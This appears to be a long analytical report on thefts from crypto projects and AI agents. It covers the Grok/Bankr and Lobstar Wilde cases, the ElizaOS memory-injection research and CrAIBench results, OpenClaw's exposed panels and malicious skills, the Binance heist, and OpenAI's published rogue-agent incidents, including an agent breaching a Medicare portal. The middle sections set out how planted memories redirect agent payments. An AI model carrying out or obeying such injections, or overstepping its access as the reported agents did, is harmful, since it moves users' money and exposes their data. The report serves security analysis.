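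A person might make the same mistake after a head injury. Ordinary payment software usually wouldn't, because it would record the number of tokens purchased and send that number. Here the model worked out the amount from the information available to it, and nothing compared the result with the intended $300. A limit of $500 per gift would have stopped the transfer regardless of the agent's error.

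The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, or 9% of the paper value, because the market couldn't absorb so many tokens at once. The story then made the token famous. Within a day its total value reached about $13 million, and the fees refilled the agent's wallet. Some traders wondered whether the mistake was a publicity stunt.

It probably wasn't, but they had a point about incentives. After the theft from Drift, its token fell sharply, so holders had reason to fear another. When a token's price depends on attention, an absurd loss can be good for holders, and they have less reason to demand that the developer prevent the next one.

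### Was Step Finance an AI agent theft?

Step Finance, a service for managing investments on Solana, lost money from its treasury on 31 January 2026. In *The $45M AI Agent Exploit That Changed DeFi Security Forever*, Noda writes that AI agents caused the loss by moving more than 261,000 SOL without authorisation, which they could do because Step's systems gave them excessive permissions. Noda gives no source for this.

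Step said on 2 February that the theft "was a result of our executive team's devices being compromised," according to Tom's Hardware's *$40 million worth of crypto stolen from Step Finance* (2026). The statement doesn't mention agents. Access to those devices let the attackers reach the treasury and fee wallets and withdraw the SOL that Step had staked (deposited to help run the network), according to Invezz's *Solana DeFi platform Step Finance shuts down after hack* (2026). Rekt's *Step Finance* reports that CertiK noted somebody had transferred control of the staked SOL to another wallet before withdrawing it. Anyone with the right keys can do that without a language model.

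The statement is also credible because it embarrasses Step's executives, who made it. Blaming AI would have suited them, as it suited Secret Network's team, but they blamed their own devices. There is no good evidence that an agent made the transfers.

Noda's post is unreliable in other ways. Its main subject is a $45 million theft in which false prices misled several trading agents, but it doesn't name the agents or the protocols that lost money. Noda also attributes Lobstar Wilde's mistake to a misread number, whereas Pash attributed it to lost memory. The post appeared on the blog of BlockEden, a company that sells infrastructure for agents. Including Step in a list of AI agent thefts would overstate the total by about $40 million, more than 200 times the size of the Grok theft.

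The size of the loss is also uncertain. Step reported losing about $40 million, of which it quickly recovered $4.7 million. CertiK counted 261,854 SOL, worth $28.9 million, and Rekt put the loss at $27.3 million. The lower figures probably leave out assets other than SOL.

Step couldn't raise new money or find a buyer, and it closed in late February, along with SolanaFloor, the news site that had just covered Lobstar Wilde. The attackers had taken the company's own treasury, so its executives had a strong incentive to guard their devices, but they failed to do so. As with Drift and Bybit, the attackers' skill explains this theft better than weak incentives do.

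### Planting false memories in ElizaOS

The Grok attacker had to get a payment order posted and carried out at once, but an attacker who can change an agent's memory can wait for the owner to make a payment and redirect it. Patlan and colleagues at Princeton University and Sentient showed how to do this to ElizaOS.

They describe everything an agent reads before it acts as its context:

$$c = (p,\ d,\ k,\ h)$$

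Here p is the user's request, d is outside data such as web pages or social media replies, k is fixed background knowledge, and h is the stored history of past conversations. The model turns c into a probability for each possible action, and the attacker changes part of c to make a harmful action likely. Direct prompt injection changes p, indirect prompt injection changes d, and memory injection changes h. In the Grok theft, the attacker's Morse code was part of Grok's p, and Bankrbot then treated Grok's reply as its own p.

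ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the language model. The model chooses an action, and a separate plug-in holds the key and carries out the action. An attacker therefore can't trick the model into revealing the key but can still trick it into choosing an action that uses the key.

The researchers first connected an ElizaOS agent to an X account and a wallet on a test network. They replied to one of its posts with a polite request for 0.001 ether, and the agent sent it. When they repeated this on the real Ethereum network, the agent sent about two dollars' worth of real ether.

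The researchers easily stopped that attack by putting text from X between markers and telling the model to treat it as data, never as instructions. But the defence failed when the owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel. The agent could see that payment in its history, and a new request seemed to follow the same pattern.

ElizaOS stores one history for all its users and all the services it is connected to. This gave the researchers a way to plant a payment order on one service and profit from it on another:

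1. The attacker sends the agent a message on Discord. Most of it imitates the format of ElizaOS's own records, with an invented exchange in which payments go to the attacker's address. The message ends with a harmless question about flowers.
2. The agent answers the question about flowers and stores the whole message in its history.
3. Later, on X, a different user asks the agent to send ether to somebody.
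4. The agent retrieves its history, which now includes the invented exchange, and sends the ether to the attacker.

The researchers carried this out on the test network, where the false record redirected every transfer request on X. The user in step 3 had done nothing wrong and could not see what someone else had written on Discord. In another test, the researchers edited the database directly, and the agent sent a payment to their address instead of the one the user gave. An attacker would need access to the database to do this, much as the aixbt attacker needed the dashboard, but many ElizaOS agents store their histories with outside companies.

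ElizaOS has a safeguard that scores the risk of a proposed trade from the token's past performance and market conditions, and blocks trades that score badly, according to Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues in *SoK: Security and Privacy of AI Agents for Blockchain* (2025). This could protect an owner from a worthless token, but it presumably wouldn't catch a payment in ordinary ether to the wrong person, because nothing is wrong with the token.

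### CrAIBench

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a test with 166 tasks and 685 attack cases, to measure the problem. Each attack adds a false instruction to the agent's memory or to the data it retrieves, and succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted.

| Type of task | Tasks | Attack cases | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic blockchain operations | 32 | 64 | Turn a withdrawal into another deposit |
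| Trading | 94 | 470 | Buy a worthless token instead of ether |
| Group votes and digital collectibles | 40 | 151 | Change the user's vote |

The attacks on basic operations were blunt, those on trading were persuasive and general, and those on votes were the most manipulative. The 94 trading tasks seem to have had five attacks each, so the cases are less varied than a reader might expect from their number.

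The researchers ran the 135 multi-step tasks on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They tried three sets of standing instructions. One had no warning beyond the data markers, another included a warning about harmful instructions, and the last required the agent to ask the user before any financial transaction.

More capable models resisted prompt injection better, and attacks on Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never worked. Cautious instructions also helped. Planted memories were much harder to resist, and 55.1% still succeeded against the most capable model. In the group voting tasks, agents often acted on the false memory even when told to get the user's confirmation first.

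That last result shows the weakness of putting a safeguard in the prompt. An instruction to ask for confirmation is text like the rest of the prompt, so a false memory that the user has already approved the action can override it. If the wallet software itself required the confirmation, the false memory wouldn't matter.

In comparing the two kinds of attack, the researchers gave the prompt injections advantages such as the user's name and the model's, while the planted memories came with only a neutral introduction. But the test also favored memory attacks by placing each false memory directly in the agent's context. It therefore measures what happens after an attacker has planted a memory. It doesn't measure how often an attacker can plant one, and the Discord experiment shows only that it was possible with ElizaOS.

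The researchers then tried to train Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, to resist memory attacks, using about 2,200 blockchain requests with planted memories and 3,000 ordinary requests. They tested it on 31 simpler, single-step tasks with 121 attacks.

| Measure | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 85.1% (103 of 121) | 1.7% (2 of 121) |
| Attack cases in which the agent did what the user asked, with no side effects | 44.6% | 85.1% |

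Cautious instructions alone stopped around 30% of the attacks on this model. Training didn't make it worse at ordinary tasks, where it succeeded 87.1% of the time.

This is a large improvement, but the model was trained on planted memories much like the ones in the test, and an attacker who knew that would try something else. Even a 1.7% success rate is uncomfortable when attempts are free, because an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 40 independent attempts. Attempts are rarely independent, since a model that refuses one message will usually refuse similar ones, but an attacker can vary the message.

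Patlan and colleagues also discuss lists of approved addresses and confirmation by email or phone. They consider a fixed list impractical for users who often pay new people, and they think constant confirmation defeats the purpose of an agent. They would prefer "fiduciarily responsible" language models, trained to handle money as a careful accountant would. Two of the five researchers are affiliated with Sentient, which has a stake in crypto agents, so their preference for a solution that keeps the agents autonomous is unsurprising. This doesn't seem to have biased their measurements, since the results reflect poorly on crypto agents.

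Their objections to fixed rules are weaker for small payments than for large ones. An owner could let an agent spend up to $50 a day freely and require confirmation above that. The owner would then lose at most $50 a day until somebody noticed, even if the model was acting on false information.

The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since released much better ones. The newer models probably resist ordinary prompt injection well. It is less clear that they resist planted memories, because greater capability helped much less against those attacks, and an agent that ignored its own history would be of little use.

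### Token funding or language models?

The cases have different causes, and the table separates what made each one possible from what made it expensive.

| Case | What failed | Could it happen without a language model? | What the token added |
|---|---|---|---|
| aixbt | Access to the control panel | Yes | Little, as the agent lost ether |
| Step Finance | Executives' devices | Yes | Little that is known |
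| Lobstar Wilde | The agent misjudged its own balance, and no limit applied | Unlikely | Nearly all the money |
| Grok and Bankr | Software took a model's public reply as an owner's order | Unlikely | The money that the thief took |
| ElizaOS tests | The agent trusted a shared history that strangers could write to | Unlikely | Nothing |

Prompt and memory injection exploit weaknesses in language models, and an agent's funding has little to do with whether they work. Patlan and colleagues tested this outside crypto on Browser Use, a popular open-source agent that operates websites. On nine web tasks, they tried to make it send a user's name, birth date and address to an outside site. Without special defences, the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. Instructing the agent to be cautious stopped most of the prompt injections, but a single planted memory often still worked. Patlan and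 colleagues also describe a 2024 demonstration in which a researcher planted false memories in his own account on ChatGPT, which OpenAI hadn't financed by selling a token.

Leaving out limits is a design choice, and funding may influence it. A product whose token depends on attention gains from being public, quick and entertaining. Letting people send money by replying to a post is all three, and so is an agent that tips strangers. A bank that worked this way would lose customers. Bankr's and Pash's choices fit this account, but neither proves it. Pash wasn't selling the token when he decided against strict rules, since strangers created it after he launched the agent. He seems to have just wanted an interesting experiment.

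Tokens more clearly increased the amount of money at risk. Pash gave Lobstar Wilde $50,000, and within days strangers had given it tokens worth almost nine times as much on paper. Grok's developer hadn't set up a wallet, but Grok's account had one with enough DRB to be worth stealing. The teams behind The DAO and the bridges knew they were holding a lot of money, but an agent's developer may not find out that the agent has any until somebody has taken it.

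## OpenClaw and Binance as comparison cases

Poly Network and Wormhole lost money without having sold a token, so token funding can't have caused every theft. It could still make thefts more likely, and one way to find out is to look at software whose makers didn't depend on token sales. OpenClaw, the free agent framework that Pash used for Lobstar Wilde, had an author with no token to sell. Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, sold a token in 2017 but has since relied on trading fees.

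### OpenClaw's access to its owner's computer

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. By the end of January 2026, more than 100,000 people had starred it on GitHub. OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer and connects a language model to messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. When the owner sends a message, the model can read files, run commands or browse the web with the owner's logged-in accounts. By default, commands from the owner's chats run with the owner's full permissions. To keep the agent away from the rest of the machine, the owner has to turn on a sandbox, a sealed-off area for running programs.

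Whoever controls the agent can therefore do almost anything its owner can. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how outsiders can try to take control by messaging the agent directly, planting a prompt injection in a web page or email it will read, or publishing a malicious add-on. The harm depends largely on the owner's choices, such as who may message the agent and which accounts it can use. An attacker who takes over an agent on a spare laptop with no logins can do little damage.

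Owners manage OpenClaw through a control panel, a web page that by default accepts connections only from the same computer. Many owners ran OpenClaw on rented servers, and in January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of panels open to anyone on the internet. The software required no password for connections that seemed to come from the same machine. Owners often put it behind a proxy, a program that receives outside traffic and passes it on, and unless they configured the proxy carefully, OpenClaw treated all outside visitors as local users.

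The number of exposed OpenClaw copies grew as the software spread. *ASTELD* (2026), which uses OpenClaw as a case study, cites outside reports of about 500,000 copies that could be reached from the internet by August. More than 30,000 had serious security problems, and attackers could take over more than 15,000 of them through known flaws. Those would be about 6% and 3% of the total, but the counts may be from different times.

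*ASTELD* also found more than 100 security advisories for OpenClaw in the five months after it became popular, including nine in four days in March. Like a long audit report, a long list of advisories doesn't necessarily mean the code is bad, since many people were looking for flaws and the maintainers were publishing them.

### Malicious add-ons

Owners get OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, from a public site named ClawHub. A skill is mostly a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, so a malicious one may only need to tell the agent or its owner to install a program. In early February, Koi Security checked 2,857 skills and found that 341, about one in eight, were malicious. The survey *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites Trend Micro's research on skills that spread Atomic macOS Stealer, which takes passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Macs.

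Automatic scanners often disagree about which skills are unsafe. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that Koc and colleagues used three scanners to analyze 67,453 skills submitted to ClawHub. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, more than 80% were flagged by only one, and about 0.7% by all three. The scanners may raise many false alarms, as the academic tools did with smart contracts, or each may miss much of what the others catch. A site that relied on one scanner would therefore risk blocking safe skills or admitting unsafe ones.

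Owners who installed no skills could still be exposed to malicious code. In early 2026 an attacker obtained the publishing credentials of the maintainer of Axios, a widely used JavaScript package, and released a malicious version. It reached computers running OpenClaw, and a security firm found signs that it had run on some of them.

Other developers, some with rich backers, built their own versions of OpenClaw. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested QClaw, a version from the Chinese internet company Tencent, and found that 113 of 205 attacks succeeded (55.1%). All the reconnaissance attacks succeeded, but they included requests such as listing the computer's users, which an agent built to run commands would normally carry out. The success rates of 85.7% for stealing credentials and 80% for sending data out are more worrying. Tencent doesn't need to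 sell tokens, so this is some evidence that the weakness comes from the design, which gives a language model broad access to a computer.

### Pressure to ship without a token

The maintainers responded quickly once researchers began publishing. A release at the end of January removed the option to run the control panel without a password or other credential. It also fixed a flaw that let an attacker take over an agent if its owner clicked a malicious link. In February the project began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, and took on O'Reilly as a security adviser. The project warns owners in its documentation that no setup is perfectly secure.

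A software maintainer can publish a repair within hours, but owners have to install it. Attackers could take over 15,000 copies through known flaws, which suggests that many owners hadn't installed the repairs or had chosen unsafe settings. The developers of a smart contract may be unable to change its code at all, but if they can, the repair protects every depositor at once.

Steinberger had no token, but other people sold one using the project's name. He originally called the software Clawdbot and renamed it in January 2026 after Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, objected. Scammers took over his old account names during the change and promoted a token called CLAWD. Its market value reached about $16 million, then collapsed after Steinberger publicly disowned it. A researcher who searched for tokens by project name could easily mistake OpenClaw for a token-funded project,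 although none of the money paid for its development.

Attention was probably part of the reason Steinberger shipped so fast, even though he had no token. Users wanted new features, volunteers sent in more changes than a small team could review, and he relied heavily on AI to write code. He told the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, "I ship code I don't read." He doesn't seem to have needed quick cash, since he had already made money from an earlier software company and said that OpenClaw was costing him thousands of dollars a month.

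Even so, career rewards can also come early. In mid-February, about three months after OpenClaw's first release, Steinberger joined OpenAI, and OpenClaw moved to an independent foundation. The average lock-up in the coin offerings of 2016–2018 was 1.1 years, so he benefited from OpenClaw's success sooner than most of those founders could sell their tokens. Researchers reported many of its faults only later.

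The comparison is limited because a founder who has sold their tokens keeps the money whatever happens next, while a programmer's reputation can still suffer. There is also no sign that OpenClaw's creator planned it as a route to a job.

The people who could fix the software and the people who stood to lose money were more separate at OpenClaw than at most token projects. OpenClaw's licence disclaims the developers' liability for damage. If each of the 15,000 vulnerable machines gave access to $1,000, the owners would have had $15 million at risk and the developers none. In Gordon and Loeb's model, a team with no share of the loss spends nothing on security. The maintainers did a lot of security work anyway, presumably because they cared about their users and their reputation, though much of it followed public criticism.

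OpenClaw therefore weakens the claim that token money is what makes teams careless. It does not weaken the broader incentive argument, since its developers also gained from growth and bore little of the loss from a breach. But the public record shows only how many OpenClaw machines were vulnerable, and nobody has added up what users lost, as the DeFi record does for stolen money.

### How the thieves reached Binance's wallets

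Binance was established and well funded. It had operated since 2017 and held more than $100 billion for its customers at the end of 2025. On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion from it, more than four times the Bybit loss, which had been the largest until then.

The following sequence comes from Binance's initial report of 3 November (Binance, 2026). Its last stages also draw on *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026).

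1. In June, Engineer A, who worked on wallet systems, wanted to install an AI coding tool. He searched online and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. Binance's security team noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he and his colleagues did.
2. In September someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B through a real job-hunting site. B had a live video interview with a supposed recruiter, who shared a social media account full of personal photos. A second interview followed, with the supposed chief executive of a company that didn't exist.
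3. Near the end of the second interview, B agreed to download a coding assignment onto his work computer. It installed malware that Binance's security software didn't detect.
4. On 20 October the attackers used B's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to get into the computers of Engineer A and Engineer C. On A's machine they found a token that let them deploy software to Binance's servers.
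5. On the evening of 29 October they logged on to C's computer, used A's credentials to deploy their own program, and had it send orders to the service that signs transactions for Binance's wallets.
6. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five wallets sent out 233.46 million XRP. Solana's currency, bitcoin and ether followed.

The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, for the Binance theft (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies this (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

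No customer could have prevented the theft, because the thieves took the money directly from Binance's wallets. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that an official at the trade group UK Finance suggested that users' own security would have played a part, but the official was speaking before Binance published its findings.

Binance stopped ordinary withdrawals soon after an alert about large transfers, but the thieves no longer needed them. They had used the signing service to set up an Ethereum feature that lets an account hand some of its powers to a smart contract. Their contract could then keep moving money from a Binance wallet without using the signing service again. The danger, as with the transactions Drift's council members signed in advance, was that an earlier approval stayed valid.

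One of Binance's own precautions also slowed its response. The company had divided control of the wallet among several systems so that a thief couldn't steal one complete key. Staff therefore had no complete key to cancel the thieves' permission, and they had to develop a special procedure during the emergency. They cancelled the permission at 00:10, about four hours after the first transfers.

### What the AI tool added

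Binance has not explained how the AI tool helped the attackers get from one computer to two others. The attackers may have tricked the tool's model with planted text or used the access the tool already had. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool could reach more than it should have.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element. He says the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad permission to deploy software were all familiar, and none needed a language model. Cybore sells a system that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a product to promote, but his account matches Binance's.

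The theft is weak evidence about how dangerous internal AI tools are. As far as anyone knows, Lazarus got from one employee to four of Ronin's validators in 2022 without using such a tool. Attackers who controlled a Binance engineer's laptop for weeks might well have found another way to reach his colleagues. The tool may just have saved them time.

### Did Binance underspend on security?

Binance had a strong reason to spend. It promised to repay customers in full from its own money and SAFU, an emergency fund built from trading fees, according to Binance's *Security Incident Update*. By 3 November it had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which left a loss of around $3.5 billion. Customers withdrew a net $4.72 billion after the theft, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026). An exchange with fewer deposits earns less in fees, although the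 withdrawals aren't a direct loss.

Based on the amount stolen before any of it was frozen, a precaution that cut the chance of this theft by one in a thousand would have been worth about $6.3 million to Binance. For the team in the worked example, which bore a tenth of a possible $50 million loss, the same precaution would have been worth $5,000. Some useful precautions cost almost nothing, such as Segal's suggestion to open outside code in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. Binance is unlikely to have considered this precaution and rejected it because of its cost.

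The incentive gap may have been inside the company. Binance bore the loss, but it relied on individual engineers to avoid dangerous downloads and report mistakes. Segal notes that an employee who becomes suspicious after a fake interview has a reason to stay quiet, since reporting it means admitting to looking for another job on a work laptop. He says he doesn't know whether that happened at Binance. He proposes that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. Anderson described the same incentive problem in banking, and it can arise without a token or investors.

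Some of Binance's publicised security spending went to protecting customers from scams. In May 2026 it said its AI systems had saved users $10.53 billion in potential scam losses, according to The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* (2026). Binance knew the danger was growing, because its research arm had warned that AI was twice as good at exploiting weaknesses as at detecting attacks. Customers can see scam protection but not controls on engineers' laptops, so we would expect this pattern from Ahnert and colleagues' model.

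But Binance also did a good deal of work that customers couldn't see. It says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026. If it faced 58 and stopped all but one, it stopped about 98.3% of them. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 58, it would have needed about a 99.8% chance of stopping each one, assuming the attempts were independent. They probably weren't, and Binance can't count any that it never noticed, but very good defences can fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

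The skilled-attackers and easy-money explanations fit this theft much better than the funding one. Binance sold half of its 200 million BNB tokens in 2017 for about $15 million. The founding team's share became available in stages over the next four years, so any early cashing out ended long before 2026. Engineers' habits on their work laptops in 2026 have little to do with how the company raised that money. After the theft, Binance also hired the security firms Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to review its procedures, much as the hacked DeFi teams switched to leading auditors (Bulusu, 2026, *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*).

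Funding may have mattered more after the theft. Binance had replaced 98% of the stolen assets by 31 October, whereas Drift's victims were getting back about one cent on the dollar six months after their loss. The theft took at most about 6% of the customer assets Binance held at the end of 2025, while Drift lost about half of its deposits. An exchange can keep most of its money offline, but a lending protocol needs its money available in the contract. Binance's size and design could explain all of the difference in repayment, though a large, steady income does make it easier to repay people.

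### OpenAI's published incidents

A company with long-term funding and a strong interest in its reputation can still release agents that misbehave. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 such cases by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. OpenAI gets its money from investors and customers. Its horizon is not entirely long-term, since employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares in October 2025, but its shares are harder to sell than a token.

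The 19 cases can't show whether OpenAI's agents are more or less safe than agents with tokens. Suppose two companies each have 40 incidents in a year, and one publishes half of them while the other publishes one in twenty. The first would look ten times as dangerous, with 20 published incidents against two. OpenAI also runs far more agents than a start-up does, so a fair comparison would have to divide incidents by the number of agents or tasks they carried out.

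Unlike a theft from a smart contract, an agent's mistake inside a company usually leaves only private logs, so outsiders depend on the company to notice and report it. Reports can also come late. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Counting published incidents would make the more open companies look worse and give them a reason to publish less.

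### What a fair comparison would need

OpenClaw suggests that fast growth produces faults, and Binance suggests that a large sum attracts thieves who can get past good defences. Token sales can bring both fast growth and large sums, so comparing projects with and without tokens would mix up the possible effects of growth, the amount of money held, and token funding itself. It would be better to match projects on the features in this table and compare only those that differ in how they raised their money.

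| Feature to match | Why it matters | Problem with the cases here |
|---|---|---|
| Money within a thief's reach | Larger sums attract better thieves | Binance held far more than any DeFi protocol |
| Speed of growth and age of the code | New code has had less testing | OpenClaw spread within months, while Binance was nine years old |
| What the software does | Lending, trading and running commands fail in different ways | No two of the cases are alike |
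| Who pays after a theft | A team that repays its users has more to lose | Binance repaid its customers, while OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability |
| How incidents become known | Hidden incidents look like safety | DeFi thefts are on a public ledger, but agents' mistakes mostly aren't |

The comparison would also have to be large and include projects that had no thefts. Suppose 4% of ordinary protocols suffer a theft in their first six months and token funding doubles that to 8%. Researchers would need about 550 protocols of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If funding raised the risk only from 4% to 5%, they would need about 6,700 of each, more than three times as many as Landsman and colleagues had in their whole study.

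Comparing each project with itself, before and after insiders were first allowed to sell, would need fewer assumptions. Researchers could check whether security work fell or thefts rose after that date. Code also ages over the same period, so they would need to compare these projects with others of the same age whose insiders still couldn't sell. But there would again be few thefts to study, because Landsman and colleagues' figures imply only about 40 hacks more than six months after launch, and insiders often can't sell for a year.

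Researchers could measure security settings instead of thefts, which are less common. This is fairly practical with OpenClaw because agents with and without tokens run the same software. Among agents with similar amounts of money, researchers could test whether owners who profit from a token are less likely to install updates, turn on the sandbox or limit payments. They could check some of this from outside but would need the owners' cooperation for the rest. They would also have to record who received the money from each token, since strangers created the tokens attached to both Lobstar Wilde and OpenClaw.

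## What the cases share and what they predict for agents

The ten cases below differ more in how each project got its money than in how it came to harm.

| Case | Money behind it | Time to cash out | Assurance before the loss | Route of loss | Who paid | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | Public token sale | About five weeks, for any holder | Public code | Reentrancy bug | Almost nobody, in the end | Hard fork |
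| Wormhole, 2022 | Trading firm | No token yet | Public code, 19 validators | Faulty signature check | Jump Crypto | $10 million bounty payment |
| Ronin, 2022 | Token and venture capital | Unclear | Five-of-nine signatures | Stolen keys, forgotten permission | Sky Mavis and investors | Higher threshold, audits, bounty |
| Nomad, 2022 | Venture capital | No token | Audit before a faulty upgrade | Code newer than the audit | Mostly users | Partial return by friendly hackers |
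| Truebit, 2026 | Token sold by its own contract | At once, at a heavy loss | None published | Arithmetic flaw | Token holders | Unclear |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | Author's own money | Three months, through a job | Warnings to users | Open control panels, malicious add-ons | Owners | Safer defaults, add-on scans |
| Drift, 2026 | Own token, trading fees | Unclear | Two long audits | Deceived signers | Mostly users so far | Delays, stricter signing rules |
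| Kelp DAO, 2026 | Private token sale | Unclear | Audits of some code | False data from a supplier's servers | Largely other projects | Supplier dropped single-verifier setups |
| Grok and Bankr, 2026 | Strangers' token | At any time | Optional limits, not in use | Chatbot's post treated as an order | Partly token holders | Block on Grok's account |
| Binance, 2026 | Trading fees, after a 2017 token sale | By 2021 | Large security operation | Engineers' computers, then the signing service | Binance | Outside reviews, court order |

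The court order is a worldwide freeze on $6.5 billion that Binance obtained in Abu Dhabi, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*.

The column on cashing out matters most to the incentive argument, and it has the biggest gaps. Public accounts of the Ronin, Drift and Kelp DAO thefts don't include the dates when insiders could sell, so we can't tell whether anyone had cashed out before security weakened. Truebit, whose token crashed years before the theft, comes closest to what critics of token funding describe.

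### Patterns in the losses

Teams usually buy assurance that outsiders can see before they buy any other kind. In the data Landsman and colleagues collected, fixed-fee firms did over 91% of the reviews before launch, while bounty hunters did 77% of those after it. A team can put an audit report on its website on the first day, whereas a bounty produces results only later, and revoking an old permission earns no praise.

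Losses then tend to come from outside the core code. The DAO, Wormhole and Truebit had flaws in their core code, but the other seven cases involved keys, permissions, staff, suppliers, settings or code newer than the last review. Smaller thefts in 2026 followed the same pattern. According to Gattermayer and colleagues, the Taiko bridge theft involved a signing key held off the blockchain, and the theft at Polymarket, a betting site, involved another company's script on its web pages.

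Most thefts happen soon after a project launches, but older projects lose most of the money. Nearly 80% of DeFi hacks came within six months of launch. Kelp DAO, Drift and Binance had all operated for at least two years when thieves took a combined $6.9 billion from them. New projects have more undiscovered faults, but it takes time to collect deposits worth stealing on that scale. This also explains why eight of the 218 thefts in Beyer's data account for half the losses.

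Security practice improves after disasters, at least for the kind of failure that caused the last one. DeFi losses in 2025 were $680.3 million, 74% below their 2022 peak, according to The Block's *Immunefi says DeFi is 'getting safer' as exploit losses fall 74%*. Flash-loan attacks made up 54% of losses in 2020 and less than 1% in 2025. To allow for the fall in crypto prices, Immunefi also measured losses as a share of deposits, and found that thieves took about 0.42% of the value locked on Ethereum in 2025. But it found that theft through stolen keys was moving to exchanges, which lost over $1.6 billion that year to failures of this general kind.

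Projects seem more willing to fix their own faults than to pay for shared defences. Harrison reports that in one week of November 2026, volunteers from the emergency group SEAL worked on 85 cases with over $38 million in losses, yet the group was still far short of its fundraising target.

### What to expect from agents launched the same way

An agent team that follows the DeFi teams' example will audit its token's smart contract, because buyers recognise contract audits, and will do much less to test the agent's permissions, memory and tools. Virtuals has already done roughly this, since its public review contest covered only contracts. Thieves would then target the wallet's permissions, the control panel, the stored memory or the developers' laptops.

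Most of the agents robbed would be new and would hold little. The worst losses would come from agents that had run without trouble for long enough to attract large sums. After a loss like that, surviving platforms would probably turn on spending limits by default.

Many projects wouldn't survive that long. Of the 275 agent tokens that Shen and colleagues followed from April 2025, 80 had stopped trading seventeen months later. At that rate, about 290 of 1,000 launched tokens would stop trading in the same period. Some of their agents would presumably keep running, with live wallets and nobody paid to maintain them.

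The record gives much less reason to expect that token-funded agents will be robbed more often than other agents with the same money and permissions. Wormhole, Nomad, OpenClaw and Binance all had security problems without a recent token sale.

### An illustrative forecast for 1,000 launches

Suppose 1,000 agents launch with tokens and everything goes as it did for DeFi protocols.

| Outcome | Estimate | Calculation | Main assumption |
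|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with an audit at launch | 460 | 46% of 1,000 | Agent teams buy audits as often as DeFi teams did |
| Breaches in the first six months | 40 | 4% of 1,000 | Agents are as easy and as rewarding to rob |
| Breaches over the whole period | 50 | 40 ÷ 0.8 | Risk falls with age as it did for contracts |
| Breached projects that had an audit | 23 | 46% of 50 | Having an audit makes no difference overall |
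| Of those, breached outside the audit's scope | 16 | 46/68 of 23 | The pattern of early 2026 continues |
| Breaches that cause half the damage | 2 | 8/218 of 50 | Losses are as concentrated as in Beyer's data |

By the same reasoning, the five largest breaches would cause about 70% of the damage. The period covered varies by protocol, because Landsman and colleagues tracked hacks until June 2025, over five years after some protocols launched and five months after others did.

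Even if the true risk were exactly 4%, the number of early breaches could vary by chance from about 28 to 52. The real range is wider because the breaches wouldn't be independent. One group of thieves may rob several projects, and one flaw in a popular framework such as ElizaOS could expose hundreds of agents at once.

The 4% is the least certain input. A thief can take a DeFi protocol's deposits, but an agent token's market value mostly reflects what buyers hope the project will be worth. Similar medians, about $320,000 for DeFi protocols one day after launch and $234,397 for agent tokens, therefore don't mean that thieves could take similar amounts. The top tenth of agent tokens also hold 91.1% of the total value. If thieves targeted only that tenth and robbed 4% of them, 1,000 launches would produce four early breaches instead of 40.

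A broader definition of a breach raises the number. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, found known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of 30 prominent agents, or about 267 per 1,000. Many of these cases were researchers' warnings with no known victim.

A forecast of total dollar losses would be close to meaningless, because the total depends almost entirely on whether two or three agents come to hold a great deal of money. Fifty thefts at the DeFi average of more than $20 million would come to over $1 billion, while fifty at the early 2026 median of $413,000 would come to about $21 million.

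### Where agents differ from contracts

The forecast works for smart contracts because their thefts are public, can be measured in money and usually can't be reversed. Much of the harm from agents has none of these features. If an agent leaks a customer's emails or gives bad advice that goes unnoticed, there may be no public record and no agreed cost.

Surveys of companies can fill some of the gap, though not precisely. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites IBM's 2026 report on data breaches, in which 21% of breaches involved an organisation's own AI models, up from 13% in the previous report. The rise in that share may mostly reflect wider use of AI, since a company with no models can't have a breach that involves one. The share of organisations that required their IT department's approval before anyone deployed an AI tool fell from 45% to 38%.

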